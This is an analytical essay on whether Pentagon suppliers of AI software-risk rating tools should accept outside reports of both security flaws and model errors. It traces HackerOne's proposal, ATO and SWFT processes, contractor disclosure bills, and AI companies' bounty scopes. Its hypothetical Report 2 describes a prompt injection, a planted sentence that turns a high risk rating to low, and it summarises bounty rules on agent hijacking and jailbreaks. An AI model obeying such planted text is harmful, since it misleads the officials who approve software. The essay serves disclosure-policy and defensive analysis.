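# Requiring AI suppliers to accept outside reports of model errors that distort risk evaluations

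## Vulnerability disclosure, and AI that evaluates risk for government

A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) is an organisation's published rules for receiving and handling reports of security weaknesses from outsiders. It sets out where to send a report, what testing the organisation permits and what will happen next, and it promises no payment. Such policies were developed for ordinary software, where a weakness is usually a coding mistake that an attacker could exploit. Government bodies are now starting to use AI tools to help judge whether software is safe to run, and these tools can also fail without an attacker, by giving a dangerous program a good rating. In June 2025 HackerOne (2025), a company that sells disclosure programmes and security testing, asked the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) to make the suppliers of these tools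 accept outside reports of both security weaknesses and rating errors.

### How a report travels

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that someone could exploit to read what they should not (confidentiality), alter what they should not (integrity), or stop the system working (availability). Suppose a customer of an online invoicing service changes one digit in the web address of her own invoice and sees a stranger's. The service has a vulnerability, even if no criminal ever notices it, because anyone could read every invoice by trying each number in turn.

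If the company has a VDP, the customer finds it on the website and reports what she did and what she saw. The company acknowledges the report and then triages it, which means sorting incoming reports by validity, severity and owner. Somebody repeats her steps to check that the stranger's invoice appears, looks for earlier reports of the same problem, estimates how serious it is and passes it to the team that runs the invoicing code. The team writes a fix and may ask her to try again. Finally, the company, the customer or both publish an account of the problem, which matters most when other organisations run the same software and need to protect themselves. Telling the supplier first and the public later, after time for a fix, is called coordinated disclosure. Policies commonly include a safe harbour, which is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the stated rules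 in good faith. Without it, a customer who opened a dozen invoices to demonstrate the problem might reasonably worry about a lawsuit.

A bug bounty works in much the same way but pays for reports that meet its rules. The money attracts people who search for flaws, but the company has to set prices and argue about which reports qualify. Under a VDP, the company owes the finder only a fair hearing, and it also receives reports from people like the invoice customer, who was not looking for anything.

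AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail. The organisation commissions it, picks the testers and the dates, and gets the results. HackerOne says it mimics attackers and covers both exploitable security holes and harmful output a model might generate. A VDP instead lets anyone send in a report at any time, though nobody may do so. HackerOne sells all three services, so it has a commercial interest in describing them as effective.

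In an AI system, a flaw is unexpected model behaviour outside the system's stated intent and scope, whether or not an attacker can exploit it. An accuracy failure is a flaw in which the model gives wrong or misleading output in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. It does not obviously fit the definition of a vulnerability, because "integrity" in computer security is about protecting data and systems from improper alteration, and a model can be wrong without having been altered. Much of the disagreement over HackerOne's proposal is about whether that difference should decide where a report goes.

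### The authorization to operate

Before a US government body runs a piece of software, an authorizing official must formally decide that its risk is acceptable. This decision, called an authorization to operate (ATO), allows the organisation to use the software, and the official is accountable for it. Since practically all software has weaknesses, the official must judge whether the work the program does justifies the remaining risk.

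The decision is based on a risk evaluation, which assesses how dangerous the software is to run. That evaluation is based on many documents, and the Pentagon's process for assembling them is the Risk Management Framework. MeriTalk, a trade news outlet on government technology, lists the framework's core documents as system security plans, risk assessment reports, and plans of action and milestones, which record known weaknesses and the dates by which the system's owner intends to deal with them.

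Since 8 September 2026, the Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) has required machine-readable evidence of the components, build integrity and application security of all software on the Department's networks. This evidence includes a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists everything inside a program, including the outside components it depends on. It also includes results from code analysis, penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input to see what breaks. The instruction requires risk management to use this evidence. It still provides for periodic, independent government tests, on the ground that automation supplies only part of what officials need.

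Under the instruction, authorizing officials are to accept the standard evidence that a shared software platform produces and avoid redundant assessments, a practice known as reciprocity. This saves a great deal of repeated work. It also seems to mean that one mistaken assessment in the shared evidence can reach every official who relies on it, though the instruction does not discuss that possibility.

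The military has long been under pressure to approve software faster. *Outpaced*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes more than a decade of sustained attention that has still not solved the problems with the approval process. Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, told reporters in October 2026 that some Army organisations will not even talk to a vendor that lacks an authorisation to operate (ATO) (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*).

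### The Software Fast Track, and where AI enters

On 24 April 2025 Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of the Department's chief information officer (CIO), signed a memo creating the Software Fast Track initiative (SWFT). According to the public announcement, the DoD CIO's *Software Fast Track Initiative* (2025), her office had 90 days to draw up a framework defining cybersecurity and supply-chain requirements, ways to verify software security and share information securely, and risk determinations led by the federal government.

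The office also published three requests for information, which are public calls for ideas and commit the government to buying nothing. The first was about the tools that companies use to secure their software supply chains. The second was about outside assessors and how they might streamline risk assessment and authorization. The third, on automation and AI, is the one that matters here. NDIA (2025), a trade association of defence contractors, reproduced its four questions in a reply:

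1. How could automation or AI streamline the Department's own risk assessments?
2. What difficulties would arise in "high trust situations" that touch the duties of authorizing officials?
3. What data would such tools need?
4. What should the Department weigh when it evaluates AI products for SWFT assessments and determinations?

*DoD CIO's Software Fast Track (SWFT) Initiative*, a set of slides by Carpenter, a Pentagon official, lays out the intended sequence. The Department publishes requirements, suppliers submit evidence, a third party assesses it, the Department approves, and monitoring continues afterwards. The slides do not show where AI fits in this sequence, but Arrington described its role. Vendors would upload SBOMs for their test and production environments, plus one from a third party, to the Department's online system for authorization records, where AI tools would analyse them.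 If everything met the requirements for a "digital ATO", Arrington said in remarks that MeriTalk reported in June 2025, "we won't have to wait on a human to review it."

That is a stronger role than giving advice. An official who reads an AI-written risk rating alongside other evidence may notice that the rating is odd. If a clean result is enough to issue the authorization, no one is there to catch a wrong answer before the software reaches the network, and it is hard to say in what sense an authorizing official made the decision. Arrington was describing a plan, and a later framework could easily have restored human review. But officials gave different accounts of who would hold the authority. The announcement promised risk determinations led by the government, while George Lamb, a director in the same department, told a conference in July 2025 that "we're going to be outsourcing the authority",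 as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*.

### What HackerOne asked for

HackerOne's letter, dated 4 June 2025, answers questions 2 and 4 of the AI request, though its opening refers to the request on external assessment, apparently by mistake. GovSignals' copy of the notice, *RFI for DoD CIO for SWFT AI*, gives a deadline of 20 May, the day NDIA replied. HackerOne's letter is dated after that, so the Department may have extended the deadline.

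In response to question 2, HackerOne argued that AI systems are unpredictable and that authorizing officials would be certifying security based on inputs that might be inaccurate. It recommended AI red teaming, before and after deployment, for any system that influences authorization outcomes. Separately, under question 4, it asked the Department to require "any provider of an AI or automated system used in SWFT evaluations" to have a VDP. Third parties, including security researchers and users of the system, could use it to report vulnerabilities or unintended outcomes. The policy would have to cover both security issues and "model behaviors that could affect the accuracy or integrity of risk evaluations".

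The duty falls on whoever provides the evaluating tool, not on the vendor whose software is under evaluation or on the Department. A company might build a rating tool on top of a language model that it rents from a large AI developer, and a third-party assessor might then run the tool for the government. Any of the three could be "the provider", and the letter does not specify which. They have very different powers to fix a problem. The assessor can perhaps only stop using the tool, while the developer can change the model but may never have seen a risk rating.

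The wording is otherwise broad. "AI or automated system" would include a conventional scanner with no machine learning. "Could affect" is a low bar with no severity threshold, so a single odd rating might qualify. But the requirement covers only SWFT, so it would not apply to a tool that informed ATOs by some other route.

The letter also gives little detail on what a supplier must do once a report arrives. It sets no time limit for a fix, does not mention publication or safe harbour, and does not require the supplier to warn the authorizing officials who have already relied on the tool. Under a literal reading, a supplier could comply by publishing an address and a few paragraphs of rules. It would be unfair to make too much of these omissions, since the letter is a three-page reply to a request for information, not a draft regulation, and HackerOne could fairly answer that the ordinary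 meaning of a VDP covers the missing parts. Federal rules cited in the letter already require civilian agencies to keep such policies. But those rules were developed around security weaknesses, and the ordinary meaning of a VDP offers little guidance on reports that a model is inaccurate.

NDIA answered question 4 differently from HackerOne. It recommended looking at factors beyond a model's accuracy, defining the question the model is supposed to answer, and developing several solutions in parallel to find the most effective. These steps all happen on the buyer's side and require nothing from outsiders.

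### What became of SWFT and of the recommendation

MeriTalk reported in June 2025 that the CIO's office promised to draft the framework by the end of July. AFCEA's *SWFT Initiative Makes Progress, Collects Information From Industry* dates the official start of the initiative to 1 June, before that framework existed. In December 2025 the Department released a summary of more than 400 replies to its three requests. According to MeriTalk, respondents who addressed AI expected it to reduce manual work in document processing and compliance checks, and raised concerns about explainability, data quality, security and scalability. MeriTalk's story does not mention disclosure policies, but a short news story is weak evidence of what several hundred companies wrote.

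After the summary, GovCIO Media & Research described SWFT as turning from a 90-day sprint into a permanent programme, with AI-driven automation as one of its pillars. But the Department does not appear to have published a final SWFT framework, and its attention had partly moved to wider reforms. MeriTalk's *DOD CIO Signals More Enterprise Tech Deals Following $9.7B Dell Agreement* reported that by June 2026 Arrington's successor, Kirsten Davies, was talking of overhauling the entire Risk Management Framework and ATO process, with changes due later in the year.

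There is no public sign that the Department adopted HackerOne's disclosure recommendation or replied to it. The best indirect evidence of its position is the September 2026 instruction, which Davies signed. The instruction does not mention SWFT, but it addresses the same issues in several places, each time without going as far as HackerOne wanted.

Under the instruction, the Department of War's components must require vendors to report to the government critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities that the vendors discover. The rule does not address whether vendors accept reports from outsiders. When a component assesses significant open-source software, it must review the project's public security disclosure policy, so the Department evidently considers such a policy informative, but it does not require vendors to have one.

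The instruction requires components to define performance benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability, verify satisfactory results before deployment and keep monitoring afterwards, duties that Harper (2026) also highlights in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*. If the Department applies these duties to AI tools that evaluate risk, it will have its own check on accuracy failures, at least those its benchmarks cover. Software teams must also record which models and versions they used to generate or test software, and include the record in the evidence package. This record could be useful for disclosure because, if somebody showed that one version of a model misjudged a class of weakness, officials could trace which programs that version had tested. But the instruction gives outsiders no way to report such a finding to the supplier.

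### Project Gatekeeper

The Army has meanwhile gone ahead with its own scheme, Project Gatekeeper, which lets companies submit code to an Army testing platform before they have a contract. The vetting is then already done if a programme manager later wants the product. Chiulli would consider it a success if a company could log in, commit its code and get a "green check mark" within minutes. David Wright, the chief architect of the Army's software centre, insisted that the project was not meant to lessen the security requirements.

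It is easy to overstate how much of this is AI at present. Before the launch, Lawrence described a project that would use AI to vet code, and GovCIO Media & Research's *Army is Launching AI-Powered, Commercial-Facing DevSecOps Platform* described AI that would give developers instant feedback and risk assessments. Gatekeeper went live on 23 October 2026. Three days later, Mitchell (2026) reported in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* that vendors with a Defense Department access card could test their code against Army standards in isolated software containers. Officials hoped to give everyone else access through Login.gov, the government's sign-on service, by mid-November. The Army also planned to add frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones. It had not named any, but it expected them to strengthen existing security tools, produce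 aggregated reports and help decide which problems to fix first.

The pre-launch descriptions may refer to AI features already in the existing tools, or they may describe features the product did not yet have. Either way, the safe reading is that Gatekeeper is currently an automated code-testing service and that the use of frontier models in its risk reporting is only planned. Deciding which problems to fix first means judging their severity, so a model that ranks a serious weakness near the bottom of the list has made exactly the kind of error HackerOne had in mind. Neither Lawrence nor Mitchell identifies the official who accepts the risk behind the green check mark.

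HackerOne's recommendation, as worded, might not cover Gatekeeper. The Army project is separate from SWFT, and if the Army assembles the tool itself from commercial models, it is even harder to say who counts as the provider.

### One tool, three reports

A hypothetical case illustrates the distinctions. A company sells the Pentagon a rating tool built on a language model. Software suppliers upload their component lists and security scan results through a web portal. The tool processes them and gives the authorizing official a risk rating of low, moderate or high, with a paragraph of reasons. One week, the company receives three reports at its security address.

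- **Report 1** comes from a supplier who changed a file number in the portal and found another supplier's scan results on the screen.
- **Report 2** comes from a researcher. A sentence typed into the description of a component, to the effect that government reviewers have already cleared it, changes the program's rating from high to low.
- **Report 3** comes from an engineer in a military office who has compared several months of ratings with the scans behind them. The tool regularly rates one class of serious vulnerability, passwords left in a program's code, as low. Nobody has tampered with anything.

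Report 1, the invoice bug described earlier, is a vulnerability in the portal that does not involve the model, and any VDP would accept it.

Report 2 describes a flaw in the model's behaviour that is also a vulnerability, because a dishonest supplier could write that sentence on purpose to corrupt the rating. A triage team used to ordinary software may still not know what to do with the report. There is no faulty line of code to correct, and a slightly different sentence might work after the company has blocked this one.

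Report 3 is an accuracy failure, so a company whose policy is limited to vulnerabilities would have good grounds to close it as out of scope. HackerOne's wording covers all three reports, but Report 3 is the only one that depends entirely on the clause about model behaviour. Report 3 involves no attacker, but a supplier who learned of the pattern could leave passwords in its code and expect the tool to pass them. Correcting the model would fix future ratings, but programs that the tool has already rated too low would stay in service until somebody told the officials who approved them.

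## The case for requiring one channel for security flaws and model errors

HackerOne's letter gives only a few short paragraphs of reasons for making suppliers accept all three kinds of report at one address, so the argument needs filling in before anyone can test it fairly. At full strength it has six premises:

1. An authorizing official relies on the tool's output, and the output may be wrong.
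2. Internal tests will miss some of the errors.
3. Outside researchers and people who use the tool will come across some of the errors that the tests missed.
4. Without a channel for reporting them, these people will mostly stay silent or publish.
5. A finder often cannot tell whether a wrong rating has a security cause or is simply the model's mistake, so one address works better than two.
6. If keeping a channel is voluntary, the suppliers who most need one will tend to be the ones without it.

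The conclusion is that the Department should require every supplier of such a tool to keep one channel open to both kinds of report.

HackerOne makes the points about officials, tests and outside observers in its letter. It does not argue that finders will otherwise stay silent or publish, or that they cannot tell causes apart, although the proposal would be hard to defend without those claims. The premise about voluntary channels comes more from the campaign for a disclosure law covering federal contractors in general. Backers of that law complain that contractors do not have to meet a standard that already applies to agencies.

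### How much the premises support

An official may be relying on a wrong answer, a problem HackerOne calls a "trust gap". The danger is greatest under Arrington's plan to grant authorizations without waiting for a human reviewer.

HackerOne says that ordinary testing may miss things when it recommends AI red teaming, but its letter doesn't explain why outsiders would find errors that a red team had also missed. A reasonable explanation is that a red team has limited time and tests only what its members think to try, while users such as the engineer in Report 3 see months of ratings of real programs. This supports hearing from users more than from independent researchers, who may have no access to a tool that the Pentagon keeps on restricted systems.

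Publishing this error could do more harm than publishing many ordinary bugs, because it would tell dishonest suppliers that the tool passes programs with passwords in their code. But besides staying silent or publishing, a finder can complain to the customer. The engineer works for the military and could tell a superior, and the Department could then press the supplier under its contract. The researcher in Report 2 has no superior in the matter and may fear a lawsuit, so the premise is stronger for people in that position.

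The most distinctive argument for a single channel is that the person reporting an error may not know its cause. Suppose a model rates a program with a password in its code as "low" risk. An ordinary bug in the software that passes scan results to the model may have cut off a long file. The program's supplier may have planted a sentence like the one in Report 2. Somebody may have tampered with the model's training data. Or the model may have learned to treat stored passwords as a minor matter. In every case the engineer sees only the word "low", and telling the causes apart takes logs and test access that only the AI supplier has.

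With two addresses, the engineer would have to diagnose the problem before reporting it. If the engineer guessed wrong, the report might go to security staff who see no attack and close it. A single address leaves the diagnosis to the people who can make it. This is a good reason to receive both kinds of report at one address, but a weaker reason to handle them afterwards with the same staff, deadlines and publication rules. Two addresses might also work if the staff at each were required to forward misdirected reports.

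Companies that already take outside reports seriously presumably need no order to publish a policy, but those that have never considered the matter are unlikely to do so unprompted. As the customer, the Department could favour suppliers with a policy when it compares bids, which would be milder than a flat requirement. A supplier could also comply with an order by putting up a web page without having anyone act on the reports. How often that happens would have to be judged from the record of existing mandates.

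### The federal mandates of 2020

HackerOne presents its proposal as consistent with "long-standing federal initiatives" and cites three measures from 2020. Two came out on 2 September. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for agencies, required federal agencies to adopt VDPs in memorandum M-20-32. OMB left the detailed instructions to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian government networks and issued them in Binding Operational Directive 20-01.

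The directive gave civilian agencies 180 days to publish a policy. Each policy had to name the systems it covered and the kinds of testing it allowed, explain how to send a report and when to expect an acknowledgement, and include a safe harbour for good-faith research. An agency could begin with a single internet-accessible system but had to cover all of them within two years. It could not require finders to identify themselves, or restrict testing to vetted people or US citizens. The directive exempts national security systems and certain systems that the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies operate, so HackerOne was offering the Pentagon a civilian precedent.

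The third measure, the Internet of Things Cybersecurity Improvement Act, became law that December. It required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines on how agencies should receive, coordinate and publish information about security vulnerabilities. The guidelines also had to cover how contractors and subcontractors that supply information systems should receive reports and share information about fixes. OMB had to ensure that agencies implemented the disclosure process.

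The Act worked by ordering guidelines and policies, so HackerOne's letter simplifies somewhat when it credits the Act with mandating VDPs across civilian agencies. The Act affected contractors indirectly, by barring an agency from buying or using an internet-connected device if the agency's chief information officer found that the device prevented compliance with the guidelines. The officer could waive the ban for national security, for research, or where another effective method secured the device.

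None of the three measures placed a general duty on contractors to keep a VDP.

### The contractor bills

H.R. 872, the *Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025*, would create one by changing the government's purchasing rules. OMB, after consulting CISA, NIST and the National Cyber Director, would have 180 days to recommend new contract language for the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The council that oversees the rulebook would then have another 180 days to review the language and make the necessary changes. The Secretary of Defense would revise the Pentagon's supplement to the rulebook on a similar timetable.

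The new rules would require covered contractors to receive information about "a potential security vulnerability" in an information system that they own or control in performing the contract. The rules would follow, as far as practicable, the disclosure process in the 2020 Act and two international standards, ISO 29147 and ISO 30111, which describe how an organisation should receive vulnerability reports and handle them internally.

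The bill uses the simplified acquisition threshold, the contract value below which agencies buy under lighter rules. That threshold has been $350,000 for most purchases since October 2025, so HackerOne's June letter was too broad in describing the bill as extending the requirement to "all U.S. government contractors". A start-up selling the Pentagon a small trial licence for a rating tool could fall below the threshold, although a young company may be the least likely to have a disclosure policy already.

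The bill also lets a civilian agency waive the disclosure duty if its chief information officer finds this necessary for national security or research, but the agency must send Congress a justification within 30 days. At the Pentagon, the Department's chief information officer could grant waivers after consulting the National Manager for National Security Systems. The chief information officer's office also launched the Software Fast Track, so officials under pressure to approve software quickly would also decide whether to waive the duty.

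Mark Warner, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, introduced the Senate companion, S. 1899, in May 2025. CyberScoop's *Senators take another swing at vulnerability disclosure policy bill for federal contractors* describes its purpose as giving contractors the same legal obligations as agencies to follow NIST's recommendations on disclosure. Like the House bill, it would work through both the general purchasing rules and the Pentagon's supplement.

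### Section 1514 of the defence bill

Representative Nancy Mace introduced the first version of the House bill in 2023. According to SecurityWeek's *House Passes Bill Requiring Federal Contractors to Implement Vulnerability Disclosure Policies*, a House committee approved it in May 2024 and lawmakers later folded it into the annual defence bill. It did not become law. The Senate version cleared committee that November but never reached a floor vote. Mace and Shontel Brown, a Democrat, introduced a new version, H.R. 872, in January 2025, and the House passed it by voice vote in March.

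The defence authorization bill offered another route, because Congress passes one every year and members attach smaller bills to it. Friedman (2025), in *House authorizers advance major defense policy bill with vulnerability disclosure, CMMC amendments*, reported that the House Armed Services Committee approved its bill for fiscal 2026 by 55 votes to 2 in July 2025, with Mace's legislation attached. Her legislation became section 1514 of the version the House passed.

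On 13 November 2025, HackerOne (2025) and twelve other organisations wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees, asking them to keep section 1514 in the final law. They argued that contractors handle large amounts of sensitive government data but don't have to meet the disclosure standard that agencies have had to meet for years, which leaves adversaries a way into federal networks. They also said that the section exempts contracts below the threshold and permits waivers.

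The signatories include Microsoft, GitHub and Schneider Electric, as well as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti (which the letter spells "Integriti"). The last three run disclosure or bounty programmes for paying customers and would gain from a mandate. Bugcrowd was also involved earlier, and said in a statement published by CPO Magazine that it was proud to have supported the bill's creation. Because these companies have a commercial interest, evidence that such policies work should come from elsewhere, and the companies are likely to say little about costs. Their interest is still a poor reason to reject the argument, since anyone can examine its steps. Support from a large contractor such as Microsoft counts for somewhat more because it would have to comply, though a company with an established programme would have little new to do.

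The letter deals with security vulnerabilities in contractors' software and systems and does not mention inaccurate AI output. By signing it, the twelve other organisations did not endorse the clause on model behaviour in HackerOne's proposal about rating tools.

House and Senate negotiators released an agreed defence bill on 8 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* records that the House approved it 312 to 112, the Senate approved it 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on 18 December. Whether section 1514 survived the negotiations is unconfirmed, and several obvious checks do not settle it.

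Section numbers don't show whether section 1514 passed, because the negotiators rearranged them. Section 1513 of the House bill dealt with telecommunications contracts, according to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, while Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) describes section 1513 of the enacted law as a security framework for AI that the Pentagon acquires. In June 2026 the legislation tracker PolicySoup still listed both S. 1899 (*Federal Contractor Cybersecurity Vulnerability Reduction Act of 2025*) and H.R. 872 as in a Senate committee. That doesn't show that section 1514 failed, because enacting a bill's text inside another law does not move the original bill out of committee.

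The purchasing rules do not settle the question either. If the law kept the timetable in H.R. 872, the Secretary of Defense has until about 13 December 2026 to finish revising the Pentagon's supplement, so the lack of a new rule before then would not be evidence either way. The authoritative record is the explanatory statement that the negotiators published in the *Congressional Record* of 10 December 2025. Unless it confirms otherwise, it is safer to assume that contractors have no general duty to keep a VDP. If Congress has not acted on the two separate bills, they will lapse when its current term ends in early January 2027.

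### From a security vulnerability to a wrong rating

Even if Congress had enacted section 1514, suppliers would not necessarily have had to accept every report HackerOne has in mind. H.R. 872 uses the Homeland Security Act's definition of "security vulnerability", which covers any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help somebody defeat a security control. A security control is a measure that protects a system or its information against an unauthorized effort to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

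Report 2 fits this fairly easily, since the model's tendency to follow an instruction hidden in a component description is an attribute of software. Suppliers have permission to fill in the description, but that permission hardly extends to instructing the tool that rates the component.

Report 3 is a close call, but the engineer has arguably reported a vulnerability as well as an accuracy failure. A supplier that wanted to close the report could point out that nobody has made an unauthorized effort to do anything. However, the definition also includes attributes that *could* help somebody defeat a control. The risk evaluation is arguably a control itself, since the Department uses it to keep insecure software off its networks and NIST's catalogue of security controls includes risk assessment. A supplier who knew of the tool's blind spot could use it to get past that control.

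CISA's directive offers some support for this reading. It uses a NIST definition of a vulnerability as a weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger, and NIST counts accidents as well as attackers as threat sources. But the directive governs agencies' own systems, and its explanation of why vulnerabilities matter is mostly about people exploiting them.

HackerOne's wording covers many accuracy failures that would remain outside even the generous reading of the bill. A tool that rated safe programs as dangerous would delay useful software without helping anybody get past a control. Scattered errors that nobody could predict would be very hard to exploit. A correct rating with a misleading explanation might cause an official to accept the wrong risk, even without an attacker.

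Because H.R. 872 covers "potential" vulnerabilities, a contractor would have to accept a report from a finder who was unsure whether the problem was a security flaw or a model error. That is close to what the argument for a single address requires. But once the contractor decided the report described an ordinary model error, it could reasonably say its duty under the bill had ended.

The bill is also narrower because it covers only systems that a contractor owns or controls in performing the contract. If the Department ran the rating tool on its own servers, the company that wrote it might have no duties under the bill, even for the portal bug in Report 1. The developer of the underlying language model might have no government contract for the work. HackerOne's proposal would apply wherever the tool runs.

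HackerOne is therefore asking to extend the precedents to new kinds of report and new suppliers. That is not an objection in itself. The precedents show that the government can require disclosure policies, and they provide usable wording on scope, acknowledgement and safe harbour. But they do not justify requiring a supplier to take reports of plain inaccuracy through the same channel. That requirement has to rest on the premises about what finders do without a channel and how little they can tell about causes, and HackerOne's letter argues for neither premise.

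The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its May 2026 text, would have the Pentagon set up a central programme for reports of both "covered AI vulnerabilities" and "covered AI incidents". Incidents include events in which an AI system materially degrades mission performance or reliability, or operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant security harm. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so Report 3 would probably qualify. The drafters apparently saw a need for a second term to cover such failures, but they put both terms in one programme, which gives some support to a shared intake channel.

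Reports under the programme would go to a Department official, who could coordinate fixes, retesting or limits on a tool's use. The bill would protect good-faith reports from service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors. The engineer in Report 3 could use that process, but an independent researcher like the one in Report 2 could not. On 22 July 2026, the House passed its bill with the programme included, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. The House and Senate were still reconciling their versions in early October, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

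## The case for keeping model behaviour out of the security channel

The largest AI developers mostly do the opposite of what HackerOne asked the Pentagon to require. They accept reports of security vulnerabilities through one channel and complaints about a model's answers through another, often a feedback button inside the product. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, runs its bug bounties through HackerOne, but its public bounty excludes hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model produces in ordinary use. HackerOne's customers set their own rules, so this exclusion does not necessarily contradict HackerOne's position. The separate channels do suggest that companies experienced in handling reports see some reason to keep the two kinds apart, and HackerOne does not discuss in its letter what that reason might be.

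### What a security team is good at

Ordinary triage works well for a bug like the one that exposed the stranger's invoice, which appears every time somebody repeats the steps. Problems with a model's behaviour can be harder to reproduce. Google announced rewards for bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google's account of the first year, reports that even a well-written report with a screen recording was sometimes not enough to reproduce the behaviour. Closely related models can answer the same question differently, and a model's tuning changes over time. If a tester tries the finder's input and doesn't see the behaviour, the report might be wrong, the tester might have made a mistake, or the behaviour might occur only once in a hundred tries.

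Google also pays only the first person to report a given bug, so its staff must decide when two reports describe the same bug. They found this hard with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. Accuracy failures raise the same difficulty. If one engineer reports that a tool underrates stored passwords and another reports that it underrates stored encryption keys, those could be one problem or two.

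Rating tools are a partial exception to the argument about skills. A security engineer has no special ability to judge whether a chatbot gave bad medical advice, but deciding whether a password in a program's code should be rated "low" is ordinary security work. The staff behind the security address may be best placed in the company to see that Report 3 is right, though they would still need whoever trains the model to find the cause of the error.

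Security staff expect to resolve a confirmed report by changing the code, but that may not be possible when the report concerns a model error. OpenAI's bounty rules excluded model issues because "they are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" (quoted in Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). Google made a similar point about jailbreaks, saying that any particular model may have an infinite number of them. The documentation for Open WebUI, a program for running language models, classes hallucinated output as inherent to the models (*LLM Output Unpredictability*). The project treats such output as a vulnerability only when it is chained with a genuine weakness in the program.

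Google security executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, direct complaints about content to the feedback function inside each product because it records the user's context and the model version. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour. Fixing it requires long-term training of the whole model, which a security engineer cannot do quickly.

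This argument is strong for small errors that occur throughout a model's behaviour, but weaker for Report 3. The scans behind the ratings already list stored passwords, so the supplier could add an ordinary rule that no program containing one may be rated "low", without changing the model. Workarounds like this will exist more often for narrower tools. But if the complaint were that the tool generally rates risk slightly too low, no such rule would be available, and the ticket might stay open for a year.

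### Secrecy and urgency

Coordinated disclosure assumes that secrecy protects people until a fix is ready. This is true of the bug in the invoicing service, because customers can do nothing about it themselves and a criminal who heard of it could read every invoice. It is not true of many accuracy failures. People who know that a tool is unreliable on some question can stop relying on it that day, and there may be no attacker to hide the error from. A supplier that applied its usual 90 days of confidentiality to such an error would withhold the warning from the people who need it.

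Report 3 fits neither pattern, because officials need to hear of the error at once and dishonest suppliers should preferably never hear of it. A private warning to the officials would serve both aims without silence or publication. The argument from secrecy therefore shows that the usual security timetable is wrong for Report 3, but not that full publicity would be right.

The remaining argument is that doubtful reports take up skilled people's time and delay the urgent reports behind them. AI-written reports have recently made this problem severe. At curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the share of bounty reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to below 5% by 2025, according to the news site TechSpot. Apple set a quota after its own surge in reports, which initially blocked genuine exploits from Bynario, a seven-person team that had used ChatGPT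 to find more than 50 in three weeks. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays for reports of flaws in shared software, paused submissions, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026).

These floods consisted of supposed security bugs, though, and the curl and Internet Bug Bounty programmes offered money. They show that receiving too many reports is dangerous, but not that accuracy reports would arrive in such numbers. Google received a seemingly manageable number of reports about its AI products in the first year, just over 140, and about one in six led a product team to act, much the same rate as in its other programmes. But Google had already ruled jailbreaks and hallucinations out of scope, so nobody knows how many more reports it would have received had it accepted them. The volume also depends on the number of users. A consumer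 chatbot has a huge number of users who will find mistakes every day, whereas a rating tool inside the Pentagon might have a few thousand, many of them paid to read its output carefully.

### Where four AI companies draw the line

OpenAI (2026) moved some way from its earlier position on 25 March 2026, when it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. By then the older programme had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The new one accepts problems that pose a meaningful risk of abuse or harm even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It lists three areas:

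- **Agents**, meaning AI products that take actions for a user. The main example is prompt injection, in which text planted by an outsider hijacks somebody else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The hijack must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts disallowed actions on its own website at scale, and other harmful actions if the finder can show plausible and material harm.
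- **Proprietary information**, such as output that reveals confidential details of the model's reasoning.
- **Account and platform integrity**, such as ways around a suspension or around controls against automated use.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on specific dangers such as biological weapons. Tricks that only produce rude language or easily searchable information are also excluded. For anything not on the list, OpenAI may pay case by case if the flaw could lead directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The old objection about fixes therefore still limits which reports qualify. The announcement does not list inaccurate output anywhere.

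Anthropic separates the two kinds of report more sharply. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical weaknesses in the company's websites and systems. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses", and gives a separate email address for safety problems and jailbreaks. Anthropic's public bounty rules, posted in May 2026, exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations by name and give a different email address. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) offers an online form for universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats. Researchers can also apply to join Anthropic's model safety bounty, which covers only jailbreaks of the filters it calls Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic's usage policy, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, asks users to report potentially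 inaccurate output by emailing the safety address or pressing a thumbs-down button.

Each of these routes makes sense alone, but a finder who cannot tell causes apart has several to choose from.

Google has changed its rules more than once. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until October 2025, excluded hallucinations and factually inaccurate answers in a user's own session, as well as wrong classifications with no convincing attack scenario. But they accepted a case close to this report's subject, in which an adversary could reliably trigger a misclassification in a security control and gain from it.
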